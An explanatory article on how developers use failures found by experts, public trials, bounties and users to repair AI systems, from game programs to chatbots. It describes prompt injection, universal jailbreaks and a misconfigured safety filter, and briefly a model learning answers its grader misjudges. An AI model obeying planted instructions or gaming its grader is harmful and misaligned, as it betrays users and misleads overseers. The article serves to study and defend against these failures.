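# Using human-found failures and exploits to improve AI systems, and where this stops working

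## How a found failure becomes an improvement

People who play against an AI system, attack it or use it often find mistakes that it makes repeatedly, and developers can use these mistakes to repair the system. Suppose a program plays a board game better than any human champion, but an amateur beats it by opening with a corner piece that nobody moves so early. The amateur keeps using this opening and, after winning ten games out of ten, writes to the developer. The developer trains the program on thousands of practice games that begin with the same opening, and the trick stops working.

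The case has four steps: find, describe, repair and test. The amateur found the failure by trying something odd. Describing it takes care, because "the program loses after these six moves" and "the program loses whenever a corner piece leaves early" are different claims that call for different practice games. The practice games were the repair. So far, the developer has tested it only by replaying the known opening, so an amateur who moves the piece in the opposite corner might still win every time.

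A systematic failure is a mistake that a system repeats whenever a describable kind of situation comes up. An exploit is a way to cause a systematic failure on purpose. The finder is whoever discovers the failure, such as an expert player, a paid tester, an ordinary user or sometimes another program. A repair is any change that a developer makes in response, such as new training data, new opponents, a new rule, a filter or a redesign.

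### Average case and worst case

A program can beat every champion and still lose to a trick because average-case and worst-case performance are different. Average-case performance is how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it usually meets, and worst-case performance is how well it does against the one that suits it least. A match against champions mostly measures the average case, since champions play sensible moves, which lead to familiar positions. A trick can lead to positions that rarely came up in training, and a thousand wins from familiar positions are weak evidence of how the program will play in these.

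Players also can't always be ranked in a single order of strength. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to exploit KataGo, a Go program that plays well above the best humans. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to amateurs.

Game theory has an exact measure of the worst case, called exploitability. It is simplest in a two-player zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Every such game has a value, which is the average payoff that the first player gets when both sides play perfectly. A perfect strategy guarantees its player at least this value on average, whoever the opponent is, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) sets out. An imperfect strategy guarantees less, and its exploitability is the shortfall. In the definition that *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) gives,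 put into plain notation:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y)

Here x is the player's strategy, v is the value of the game, y is any strategy the opponent might choose, and u(x, y) is the player's average payoff when x is played against y. The second term is therefore the player's average payoff when the opponent chooses the y that makes it lowest.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game's value is 0, because either player can break even on average by choosing each option a third of the time. Suppose a player instead chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. The table shows how much each of the player's options contributes to the average payoff against each of the opponent's options.

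| Opponent always plays | From rock (50%) | From paper (25%) | From scissors (25%) | Player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Paper | −0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | +0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |

The opponent's best reply is paper, which gives the player an average of −0.25 points a round. The opponent cannot do better by mixing options, since a mixture gives a weighted average of the three rows. The exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25 points per round, or 250 points over a thousand rounds.

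The same player can look strong on average. Against ten opponents, nine who always play scissors and one who always plays paper, it earns an average of (9 × 0.25 − 0.25) / 10 = 0.2 points a round, while a player who mixes the three moves evenly earns nothing. Ranking the two by average score would favor the biased player, even though its exploitability is still 0.25 and it will lose points once enough opponents switch to paper.

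Real programs show the same split. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) compares 43 programs from old rock-paper-scissors competitions over games of 1,000 rounds. Phasenbott won 232 points a game on average but lost 112 a game to the opponent that did best against it. Shofar won only 152 a game on average, but no opponent took more than 17 a game from it. Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither the average nor the worst result is enough by itself, which seems right, because a player that chooses at random is almost impossible to exploit but never profits from an opponent's weakness.

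Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in large games. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, calculated it for cut-down versions of poker, not for the full game that their program Libratus played. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. As Wang and colleagues point out, people can only get a lower bound. An exploit that reliably wins proves that the exploitability is at least as large as the exploit's gain over the value of the game. The amateur's ten wins with the corner piece in effect gave a rough estimate of such a bound. A search that finds nothing proves very little, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong places.

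### Self-play, adversarial training and red-teaming

Many game programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, count past versions as copies, but *Beyond Games* (2023) finds no accepted standard definition of self-play. The method is attractive because the opponent improves as the learner does, so the learner always faces an opponent of about its own skill.

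Self-play tends to remove easy exploits, because each copy is rewarded for punishing the other's mistakes. Idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no one can exploit, but practical versions carry no such guarantee. A learner that always plays rock can learn to beat its copy with paper, then to beat paper with scissors, then scissors with rock, and it can repeat this cycle without ever reaching an even mixture of all three. Also, if neither copy ever moves the corner piece early, neither gets any practice at answering that move.

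Adversarial training addresses this gap by training the system on inputs or opponents chosen because they make it fail. The method became established in image recognition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer generates misleading images during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. Stronger attacks in training produce a more resilient model, but the method requires extra computation and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary images.

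With language models, developers more often use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that the malicious inputs come from human testers, other language models or attacks on products in use, and that the model is rewarded for resisting them. They add that such collections are small, so a model can quickly fit the attack patterns they contain and stay vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense", but also reports that developers' work on robustness has made the safeguards of leading models much harder to get past. Both can be true, because a repair may make an exploit much harder to find without removing the weakness behind it.

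Many of these failures come from red-teamers, people whom a developer asks or pays to make a system fail before others do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse, so a red-teamer may also look for situations that the system handles badly, without attacking it. People write attacks slowly, and *PIPETTE* (2026) describes the now common practice of using an automated red-teamer to collect attacks that work and then training the model on them.

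A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a language model's input so that the model follows that person's instructions. For instance, a user may ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to send the user's files elsewhere. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues note. In direct prompt injection, the user types text meant to override the developer's rules.

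A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, unlike in an indirect prompt injection, where the user is often the victim.

### Four conditions

Turning a found failure into an improvement depends on four conditions: someone or something can recognise the failure, the failure can be repeated, someone knows what the right behaviour would have been, and the developer can test the repair with something other than the signal used to train it. The board-game program easily meets the first three, but many systems that people care about more do not.

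Recognising a failure is easy when the outcome is clear, meaning that a rule, score or program can settle it without anyone's judgment. A lost game is a clear outcome, and a successful prompt injection often is too, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the file or ran the command. A jailbreak is harder to score, since someone has to decide whether the answer really contained the forbidden help or only sounded as if it did. Even clear outcomes need some checking. In the training that Wallace and colleagues describe, an automated attacker can succeed by editing things that no real attacker could reach, so they check each attack for validity and give invalid ones no reward.

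A developer cannot study or repair a failure that happens once and never again. If a system behaves partly at random, the developer has to measure how often the failure occurs. Over twelve rounds, the player who favours rock would play it about six times and a player with no preference about four times, but chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Over a hundred rounds, the counts would be about 50 and 33, a gap that chance rarely produces. The rate also depends on how the tester counts. Suppose an attack on a language model works once in twenty attempts on average, and each attempt is independent. If the tester counts attempts, the attack success rate is 5%. If the tester allows twenty attempts per scenario and counts the scenarios in which at least one succeeds, the rate is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The weakness is the same in both cases, so comparing rates from before and after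 a repair means little unless the tester counts the same way both times.

Correcting a failure requires knowing the right behaviour, but in games the developer does not have to supply it. The board-game program learned how to answer the corner move by playing the position many times, with the results showing which answers worked. In image recognition, a person knows the correct label, for example that a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign. The right behaviour is nearly as clear for prompt injection, where the model should ignore the planted text and finish the user's task. Wallace and colleagues reward the defending model for both parts, because a model rewarded only for resistance could do well by refusing to do anything. But a finder can also show that a piece of advice was bad when nobody can write down, or agree on, the good advice that should replace it, so the developer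 knows what to discourage but not what to train the model to do instead.

The fourth condition is the easiest to neglect, and a test can fail it in two ways. The first is by reusing the training examples. A replay test, which reruns known failures on the repaired system, is worth doing because it catches a repair that did not work at all. But it cannot distinguish a program that has learned to handle early corner moves from one that has learned a single six-move sequence. For that the developer needs a fresh attacker, a person or program that has access to the repaired system and searches it for new failures. The 43 rock-paper-scissors programs, for example, lost 316 points a game on average against the worst opponent already in the field. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the average loss rose to 420, so the existing opponents had revealed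 only about three quarters of the weakness that the new ones found.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which Tramèr and colleagues got past 13 existing defences for image classifiers by designing attacks to fit them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that a Go program repaired to stop known attacks could still be beaten by newly trained attackers.

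A test can also reuse the judge from training. Suppose a developer rewards a chat model whenever a grading program rates its answers harmless. The grader is an imperfect proxy for what the developer wants, and Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem goal misspecification. The model may learn to write answers that the grader misjudges. If the developer then tests the repair with the same grader, the score will still look excellent, even on new questions, because the grader makes the same mistakes in the test as in training. An independent check needs another source of information about what counts as a failure. In a game, the final score already provides one. Elsewhere, the developer has to find people, or some other measurement, whose mistakes differ from the grader's.

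## Choosing people to look for failures

A developer who wants people to find failures can keep an expert on hand, open the system to the public, pay for attacks that work, or collect complaints from ordinary users. Each approach brings in different people, who try different things. Games provide good records of the first two approaches because it is clear who won.

### A resident expert

In October 2015 Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo, a Go program built by the London company DeepMind. DeepMind then invited Fan back as an adviser. According to MIT Technology Review, he helped the team evaluate and strengthen the program before its next match, in March 2016, against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles.

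In the documentary *AlphaGo* (transcribed in Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*), Fan recalls playing the program morning and afternoon to learn its strengths and weaknesses, and finding a "big weakness". A team member explains that AlphaGo handled most positions extremely well but completely misjudged a few kinds, for example by treating lost stones as safe. The team found it very hard to predict which positions it would misjudge.

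David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a misjudgment that lasted for tens of moves. A visitor who plays a single game will probably see nothing wrong. Someone who plays 14 games has a 96% chance of seeing at least one delusion (1 − 0.8^14), and someone who plays every day will see enough to start comparing them.

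A resident also learns what normal play looks like. Quartz reports that Fan played AlphaGo nearly every day for a year and noticed that it became more cautious once its estimated chance of winning passed about 70%. During AlphaGo's first game against Lee, Fan recognised this change from one quiet move that a newcomer could easily have taken for a mistake. The program's estimate turned out to be 74%.

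The documentary shows the team trying several changes to fix the weakness, running short of time and freezing the code with the delusions still in it. Silver predicted a 4–1 win from the one-in-five rate, and AlphaGo did win 4–1. Lee won the fourth game with a sequence that AlphaGo had not predicted. Silver's prediction was partly lucky, since five games at that rate contain exactly one delusion only 41% of the time.

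The team could also mistake a correct judgment for a delusion. Silver recalls that everyone was convinced AlphaGo had misjudged the fifth game too, until the last few moves showed that it was winning. He concludes that designers should trust a system whose judgment is better than theirs. But the team had good reason to be suspicious after the fourth game, and the result of the fifth settled the question.

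One adviser costs little compared with a public event, can work on an unreleased system in private, and can answer the developers' questions about what happened. But one person brings only one style and one level of skill. Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, the highest rank, so Fan's games could reveal only a limited amount about how AlphaGo would respond to the ideas of the very best players. An adviser's motives also matter. Fan took the invitation as a sign of respect when other players were dismissing him as not a real professional, and he later called AlphaGo a partner in understanding Go. Such enthusiasm keeps an unpaid or modestly paid expert playing for months, but an expert who comes to admire a system might also become slower to call its odd moves wrong.

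### A public trial

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. On April 13, 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that beating the champions once did not show that the program could cope with everything the public might try. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program. After the match, OpenAI announced the Arena, four days in which anyone could play against OpenAI Five, to learn how far people could exploit the program (OpenAI, 2019).

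The program won 7,215 games and lost 42, a widely reported win rate of 99.4%. However, the human team abandoned 3,140 of the games counted as wins, sometimes after picking heroes but before play began. Berner and colleagues count these as wins because people mostly quit games they were losing and the program never quits. That is a fair way to score a contest, but a game abandoned before play begins cannot expose a weakness. Among the games that people finished, the program won 4,075 and lost 42, or about 1%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives the 4,075 wins alongside the 99.4% rate, which was calculated from all 7,215 wins.

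The loss rate depends even more on which teams' games are counted. GamesBeat also reports that the teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, which implies they played about 175.

| Count | Human successes | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 42 | 7,257 | 0.6% |
| Games played to the end | 42 | 4,117 | 1.0% |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 | 3,193 | 0.9% |
| Games by those 29 teams | 42 | about 175 | 24% |

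The last row doesn't show that one team won ten games in a row. If humans had the same 1% chance of winning every finished game, a given run of ten games would produce ten wins about once in 10^20 tries. That team must have had something most others lacked, such as unusual skill or a way of playing that the program answered badly. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. A fixed version is useful for finding systematic failures because, if a trick fails against a program that keeps changing, a team can't tell whether the program has changed or the trick only ever worked by luck.

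The day after the OG match, Irpan (2019) predicted in *openai finals* that somebody would find a cheap trick and that the number of players would matter more than their skill. The number did matter, since the first human win came in game 459, more than six hours after the Arena opened. But the 115 people who beat the program were mostly elite players, and 63% of them held the game's top rank. The trial seems to have helped mainly by reaching experts whom OpenAI would not have known to invite. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody found the easy exploits that defeat hand-programmed bots. The winners' skill supports this, at least for a four-day trial.

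OpenAI did not have to pay these people, who spent two and a half hours each on average, with one spending nearly thirty. A public leaderboard gave them a reason to compete. Irpan points out that professional teams had another reason to try, because they would get free publicity if they beat the program consistently and could keep quiet if they failed. OpenAI had to supply the computing power, which Irpan guesses is why the trial was so short. OpenAI was also retiring the program from competition, so the Arena served more to measure the program's weaknesses than to repair them.

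An audience can also search for failures by choosing the conditions a system has to work in. OpenAI (2018) describes a match in August 2018 against five very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI Five picked its own heroes for the first two games and won both, after estimating its chances at the start as 95% and 76.2%. For the third game, the audience deliberately picked a bad combination of heroes for the program. Its estimate began at 2.9% and rose to 17% at one point, but the program lost after about 36 minutes.

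The audience didn't have to play well to cause this defeat, but the defeat doesn't show that they had found an exploit. An expert human team might also have lost with those heroes, in which case the program did nothing wrong. OpenAI could have tested this by giving the same heroes to a human team of equal strength. The program also picked its own heroes in the first two games, so an opponent in an ordinary match could not have forced this combination on it.

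### What a clean trial proves

Suppose that a developer invites people to break a system and nobody succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p so large that this chance falls below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

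because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 clean attempts, the developer can say that the success rate is probably below 1%, and with 3,000 attempts, below 0.1%. No number of clean attempts brings the bound to zero.

We can check the rule against the Arena's later results. After 458 games without a loss, the bound was 3/458, or 0.66%, and the final loss rate over all games was 0.58%. If people abandoned the early games as often as the later ones, only about 260 of the 458 were played out. The bound for finished games would then be about 1.2%, against a final rate of 1.0%. So the rule forecast the average loss rate well, but it could not have predicted that a single team would win ten games in a row.

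The reason is that 3/n describes only attempts like those already made, and skilled people change their approach. After OG's defeat in April 2019, its player N0tail said in an interview quoted by Irpan that OG would surely win at least one of five more games and would be winning very reliably by the fiftieth. Nobody tested this forecast, and players who have just lost may be too hopeful about a rematch. But suppose it is roughly right, and that an expert loses 20 games while learning how a program plays, then wins 80% of the time. A trial that stopped after those 20 games would give an upper bound of about 15% on the expert's win rate, but the expert would win about 24 of the next 30 games.

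Lee Sedol approached the AlphaGo match in a similar way. Silver recalls that Lee, while losing the third game, created a double ko, a pattern of repeated captures that earlier Go programs had never handled correctly. AlphaGo handled it perfectly. Lee tried something else in the next game and won. The developers had learned very little about the fourth game from Lee's three straight losses, because he was using those losses to decide what to try.

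People also share what they find. Suppose one player in a thousand knows a trick that always works. A trial with 300 players, one attempt each, has a 74% chance of missing it (0.999^300). If it does, the developer will correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of players can win. But if the player who knows the trick then posts it online, anyone who reads the post can win. Brockman said that in the Arena, the Dota community worked together to catalogue the program's weaknesses.

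Counting attempts can also make a trial look larger than it was. If 100 people each try one idea ten times against a system that responds the same way every time, the developer has 1,000 attempts but only 100 ideas, so the upper bound on the failure rate should be 3%, not 0.3%. A careful report of a trial that found no failures would therefore give the number of people, how long each worked and what they already knew about the system, as well as the number of attempts.

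### Bounties and paid competitions

A bounty pays people for results rather than time. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security flaws, but a flaw in a language model is harder to define, since almost anyone can get a strange answer out of a chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, limited its bounty to universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards on many forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the results and is named after filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

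In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. To win the full amount, someone had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, and nobody did. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for a week, with eight levels of one question each. Of the 339 people who took part, four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

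No one won in the first test, which put an upper bound of 3/183, or 1.6%, on the share of such people who could win. In the public test, four out of 339 people won, or 1.2%. The comparison is loose, because the prototype refused many harmless requests and the newer version was built to refuse fewer. Still, a success rate of about 1% per person was consistent with the first test and high enough for the public to break the system within a week. For a safeguard against rare but very harmful requests, a developer learns more from whether anyone got through, and how long it took, than from the share of people who failed.

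OpenAI used a similar target in its 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5. It offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks. Participants applied or were invited, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These restrictions keep dangerous answers away from the public, but they also exclude unknown experts whom an open trial might attract and stop other developers from learning directly from what participants find.

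These rules shape what people look for. A prize for the first complete success gives people little reason to report a method that works on six questions out of ten, even though the developer would want to know about it. It also makes their pay uncertain. The $55,000 in prizes for Anthropic's public test comes to about $15 an hour over the roughly 3,700 hours people spent on it, and nearly everyone earned nothing. Many must have come for the challenge or for the reputation they would gain by winning. A tester paid by the hour has less reason to give up on an unpromising idea and can report small oddities that no prize covers, but also has less reason to hurry.

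A competition can instead reward many successes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 22 AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions, in 44 realistic scenarios. An attack counted if it made an agent break a stated policy, for example by giving out private data or making a forbidden payment. People submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 (about 3%) worked. Despite this low success rate, nearly all of the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts at each policy.

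Such a competition gives the developer thousands of example attacks, far more than a resident expert could write, but many exploit the same weaknesses. Contestants earn points for each success, so once an attack works, they have good reason to reuse it on the next agent with a few words changed. Zou and colleagues found that attacks often did carry over from one agent to another. Contestants also have no reason to look outside the listed scenarios, so the organisers have to think of the right policies beforehand.

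### Ordinary users

Most people who come across a system's failures are not looking for them. In the Arena, people could play alongside the program instead of against it. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports 35,466 of these cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones.

These players could see things that opponents were unlikely to notice. OpenAI had trained the program only with copies of itself as teammates, and was surprised that it could play with people at all. After an early cooperative match, the commentator Sheever said that a hero controlled by the program had died trying to help her, as if it assumed she knew what she was doing, which she said she did not. She enjoyed this, but it hints at a possible systematic failure, in which a program that has only had expert teammates relies too much on a weaker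 one. Opponents trying to win had little reason to look for this, and the leaderboard did not record it.

Users find failures roughly in proportion to how often they happen, so they are good at finding common ones. A large enough group of users can find rare ones too. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times a day in a product with a million conversations a day. If one in a hundred affected users reports it, the developer will hear about it about every ten days. But users do not report mistakes they do not recognise, such as wrong answers that sound right, however often they happen.

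The developer pays almost nothing for these reports, but the failures disrupt users who are trying to get something done. These users want the task to work, so they usually rephrase the request or give up, and few will repeat the mistake ten times to see what causes it. A red-teamer who wants a prize has to show a method that works, whereas a user may send only a complaint that the program "played badly", with no record of the hero, teammate or moment in the game.

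## Turning a report into a described kind of failure

A developer can fix almost nothing from a complaint that a program "played badly". The developer first needs to know which situations cause the mistake, how often they come up, how much harm it does, and which part of the system is responsible.

### From a complaint to a cause

Suppose a rail company's chat assistant consists of a language model and a program that looks up timetables. A passenger writes, "Your assistant got the last train wrong and I had to take a taxi."

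An engineer first tries to reproduce the failure. She finds the conversation in the logs and runs it 20 times with the same model and settings. In 18 runs the assistant says the last train leaves at 23:40, although there is another at 00:25. Twenty correct answers would not have ruled out a fault, since a mistake that happens 10% of the time has a 12% chance of not appearing in 20 runs (0.9^20).

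Next she looks for the smallest case that still fails. The conversation has nine messages and mentions a concert, two children, a railcard and a folding bicycle. She deletes one item at a time and puts it back only if the mistake disappears. Because the assistant answers correctly one time in ten anyway, she treats the mistake as gone only after three correct answers in a row, which would happen by chance once in a thousand tries. She ends up with the single question "What is the last train from Leeds to York on Saturday night?"

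She then varies this question to see where the failure begins and ends. Other stations and other days make no difference, but the departure time and the wording do:

| Wording | Last train leaves | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "on Saturday night" | before midnight | 0 of 60 |
| "on Saturday night" | after midnight | 54 of 60 |
| "early on Sunday morning" | after midnight | 1 of 60 |

The assistant answers correctly when the last train leaves at 23:58 but not when it leaves at 00:02. She can now describe the kind of failure: when someone asks about a night, the assistant leaves out the trains after midnight. A narrower description, such as "wrong about Leeds to York", would lead people to fix that route and leave every other route broken. A broader one, such as "unreliable about late trains", would lead them to repair answers about the 23:00 train that are already correct.

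To estimate how often this happens, she reads 1,000 conversations picked at random from the month's 200,000. Twelve of them ask about a night on a route with a train after midnight. That suggests 2,400 such conversations a month and, at a 90% failure rate, about 2,160 wrong answers, whereas the company received three complaints. Twelve is a small count, so the true number of wrong answers could be between about 1,100 and 3,800.

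She also asks 50 affected passengers what happened next. Ten took a taxi, at £40 on average. If they are typical, the failure costs passengers about £17,000 a month. Another failure, in which the assistant misreads misspelled station names, might happen 10,000 times a month, but each person would only spend a few seconds retyping. Someone who ranked the two by frequency alone would fix the spelling failure before the more harmful one.

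The last step is to find the cause. The training data may have included too few questions about night trains (missing data), or training may have rewarded quick answers over asking which date the passenger meant (a wrong objective). The company's timetable may not list trains after midnight (limited input), or the lookup program may pass on only part of a complete timetable (a faulty interface). She checks the timetable, which does list the 00:25. When she pastes the whole night's trains into the question, the assistant answers correctly 59 times out of 60. The fault is therefore in the lookup program, which returns only trains dated Saturday, while the 00:25 has Sunday's date. Training the model on corrected answers would have been a bad repair, because it would have taught the model to name trains that the lookup program had not returned.

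Faults between components also occur in real systems. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at the hacking conference DEF CON where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests. While reading the reports, the organisers discovered that they had connected the two models too permissively. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of refusing outright. This made jailbreaks easier, and training either model further would not have corrected the setting.

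### Writing tests in bulk

An engineer who varies a question by hand may think of a dozen versions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing hundreds by filling in blanks in template sentences. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. For example, a program that rates sentiment should not rate "The food is not poor" as negative. An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the city in a tweet about an airline. A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet should never make its rating more positive.

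Invariance and directional tests are useful when nobody has written down the right answers, because the tester only needs to know how two answers should relate to each other.

In late 2019, the commercial sentiment programs of Microsoft, Google and Amazon all failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT, a research model, failed on 85% of them, even though it correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. The failure didn't show in the benchmark score because the score averaged over many kinds of negation, most of them easier.

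Ribeiro and colleagues also gave 18 people two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the templates. The table shows averages per person and counts only bugs that the person rated as worth fixing or more serious.

| | Unaided | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
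| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list, which took almost no effort to provide. With the templates, testers produced about 40 times as many cases but found, on average, less than one extra bug each, a difference that could be chance in groups of six. The unaided testers had mostly tested a few abilities, such as vocabulary and coping with typing errors. The method also helped people who knew their system well. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment program found many new bugs, even though the product had already been through many rounds of complaints and fixes.

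People still had to think of the tests. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool that uses the language model GPT-3 to do much of this work. GPT-3 reads a few existing tests and writes dozens of similar ones. AdaTest runs them on the system under test, and a person reviews only those that failed or came closest to failing. The person keeps the valid tests, which GPT-3 uses as examples for writing the next round. Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList.

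In another study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a moderation program would rate as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed their own. They always used AdaTest second, so practice explains some of the gain, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that it accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a factor of four due to AdaTest. Half the participants were progressives and half conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Other people from each side then checked the statements written for that side, and accepted those by their own side about twice as often as those by opponents. A language model can suggest tests, but someone still has to know what counts as a mistake, and outsiders often get this wrong.

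Using AdaTest, Ribeiro and Lundberg also found that a first repair often goes too far. Microsoft's sentiment program rated neutral statements such as "I am a racial minority" as negative. When they gave a different model, RoBERTa-Large, extra training on such statements, it often rated even strongly positive or negative sentences about immigration as neutral. The added examples were all neutral, so the model had learned a cruder rule than the testers intended. A further round of tests that included negative sentences corrected this. In the experiments, finding and fixing such side effects took three or four rounds on average.

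The failure rates in both papers are out of date, because the programs and GPT-3 were far weaker than the programs of 2026. The results about testers are probably less dated, because a list of abilities would still remind people of things they forget to test, and outsiders would still misjudge what a group finds acceptable.

### Searching the logs for clusters

A developer with many recorded conversations can also use a program to look for the pattern. The program groups the conversations by topic, language, user setting or similarity of wording, and lists the groups with unusually many errors. In the rail example, a group of questions about Saturday nights might have stood out before anyone complained. The method requires a way to mark errors first, and it produces false alarms. If 2% of all answers are wrong and the program compares 200 groups of 100 conversations, about three groups will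 have an error rate of 6% or more by chance. The engineer therefore has to check each suspicious group on new conversations.

OpenAI traced an odd habit of ChatGPT in much this way. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, a safety researcher noticed a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers and asked for a count. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time. The mentions became more frequent after GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses.

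The cluster led OpenAI to the cause, which was a wrong objective. A reward used to train that personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI switched the personality off in March 2026 and removed the reward. But a third of the mentions came from responses that didn't use the personality, because later training had spread the habit, so "Nerdy talks about goblins" would have been too narrow a description.

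### How outside reports reach developers, or don't

Finders outside the company can do some of this work themselves if they know that the developer needs it. At DEF CON, finders submitted 200 reports, and the judges sent most back at the first check, usually because the finder had one example of a known weakness and no evidence of a systematic failure. The judges then offered $50 for an interesting single example and $500 for a systematic one. Finders responded by mass-producing single jailbreaks, and the judges stopped paying for these by the end of the first day. One security engineer, annoyed by the early rejections and the new rule, kept talking to the judges and won two $500 prizes and a further $1,000 for the best body of work. This suggests that finders can learn to describe a kind of failure within two days, at least with patient judges in the same room.

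Software security has had a routine for handling flaws reported by outsiders for some thirty years. The finder tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw only after the vendor has had time to repair it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a similar process for machine-learning models, in which finders compare a model's behaviour with the purpose its developer has stated.

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Of the policies that took a position on each issue, nine out of ten accepted reports about copying a company's model, but only three out of eleven accepted reports of jailbreaks and one out of seven accepted reports of false statements by the model. Some vendors argue that they cannot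 fix these problems directly. This is partly true, since no single change to a model removes them. Still, discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents in the study, while 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

Where a reporting channel exists, its form may not collect what the engineer needs to reproduce the failure. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had 7 to 53 fields. Developers said they need the model's version, the product through which the finder reached it and the finder's location, but most forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text.

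Invalid reports take reviewers' time away from good ones. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for OpenAI and others, more than quadrupled during three weeks of March 2026. Most were false alarms or poor reports written with AI. The submissions concerned software in general, but the same staff and filters may handle reports about models. Duplicates are harder to blame on finders, who usually cannot see what others have submitted. McGregor and colleagues suggest publishing accepted reports, which would also give newcomers examples to follow.

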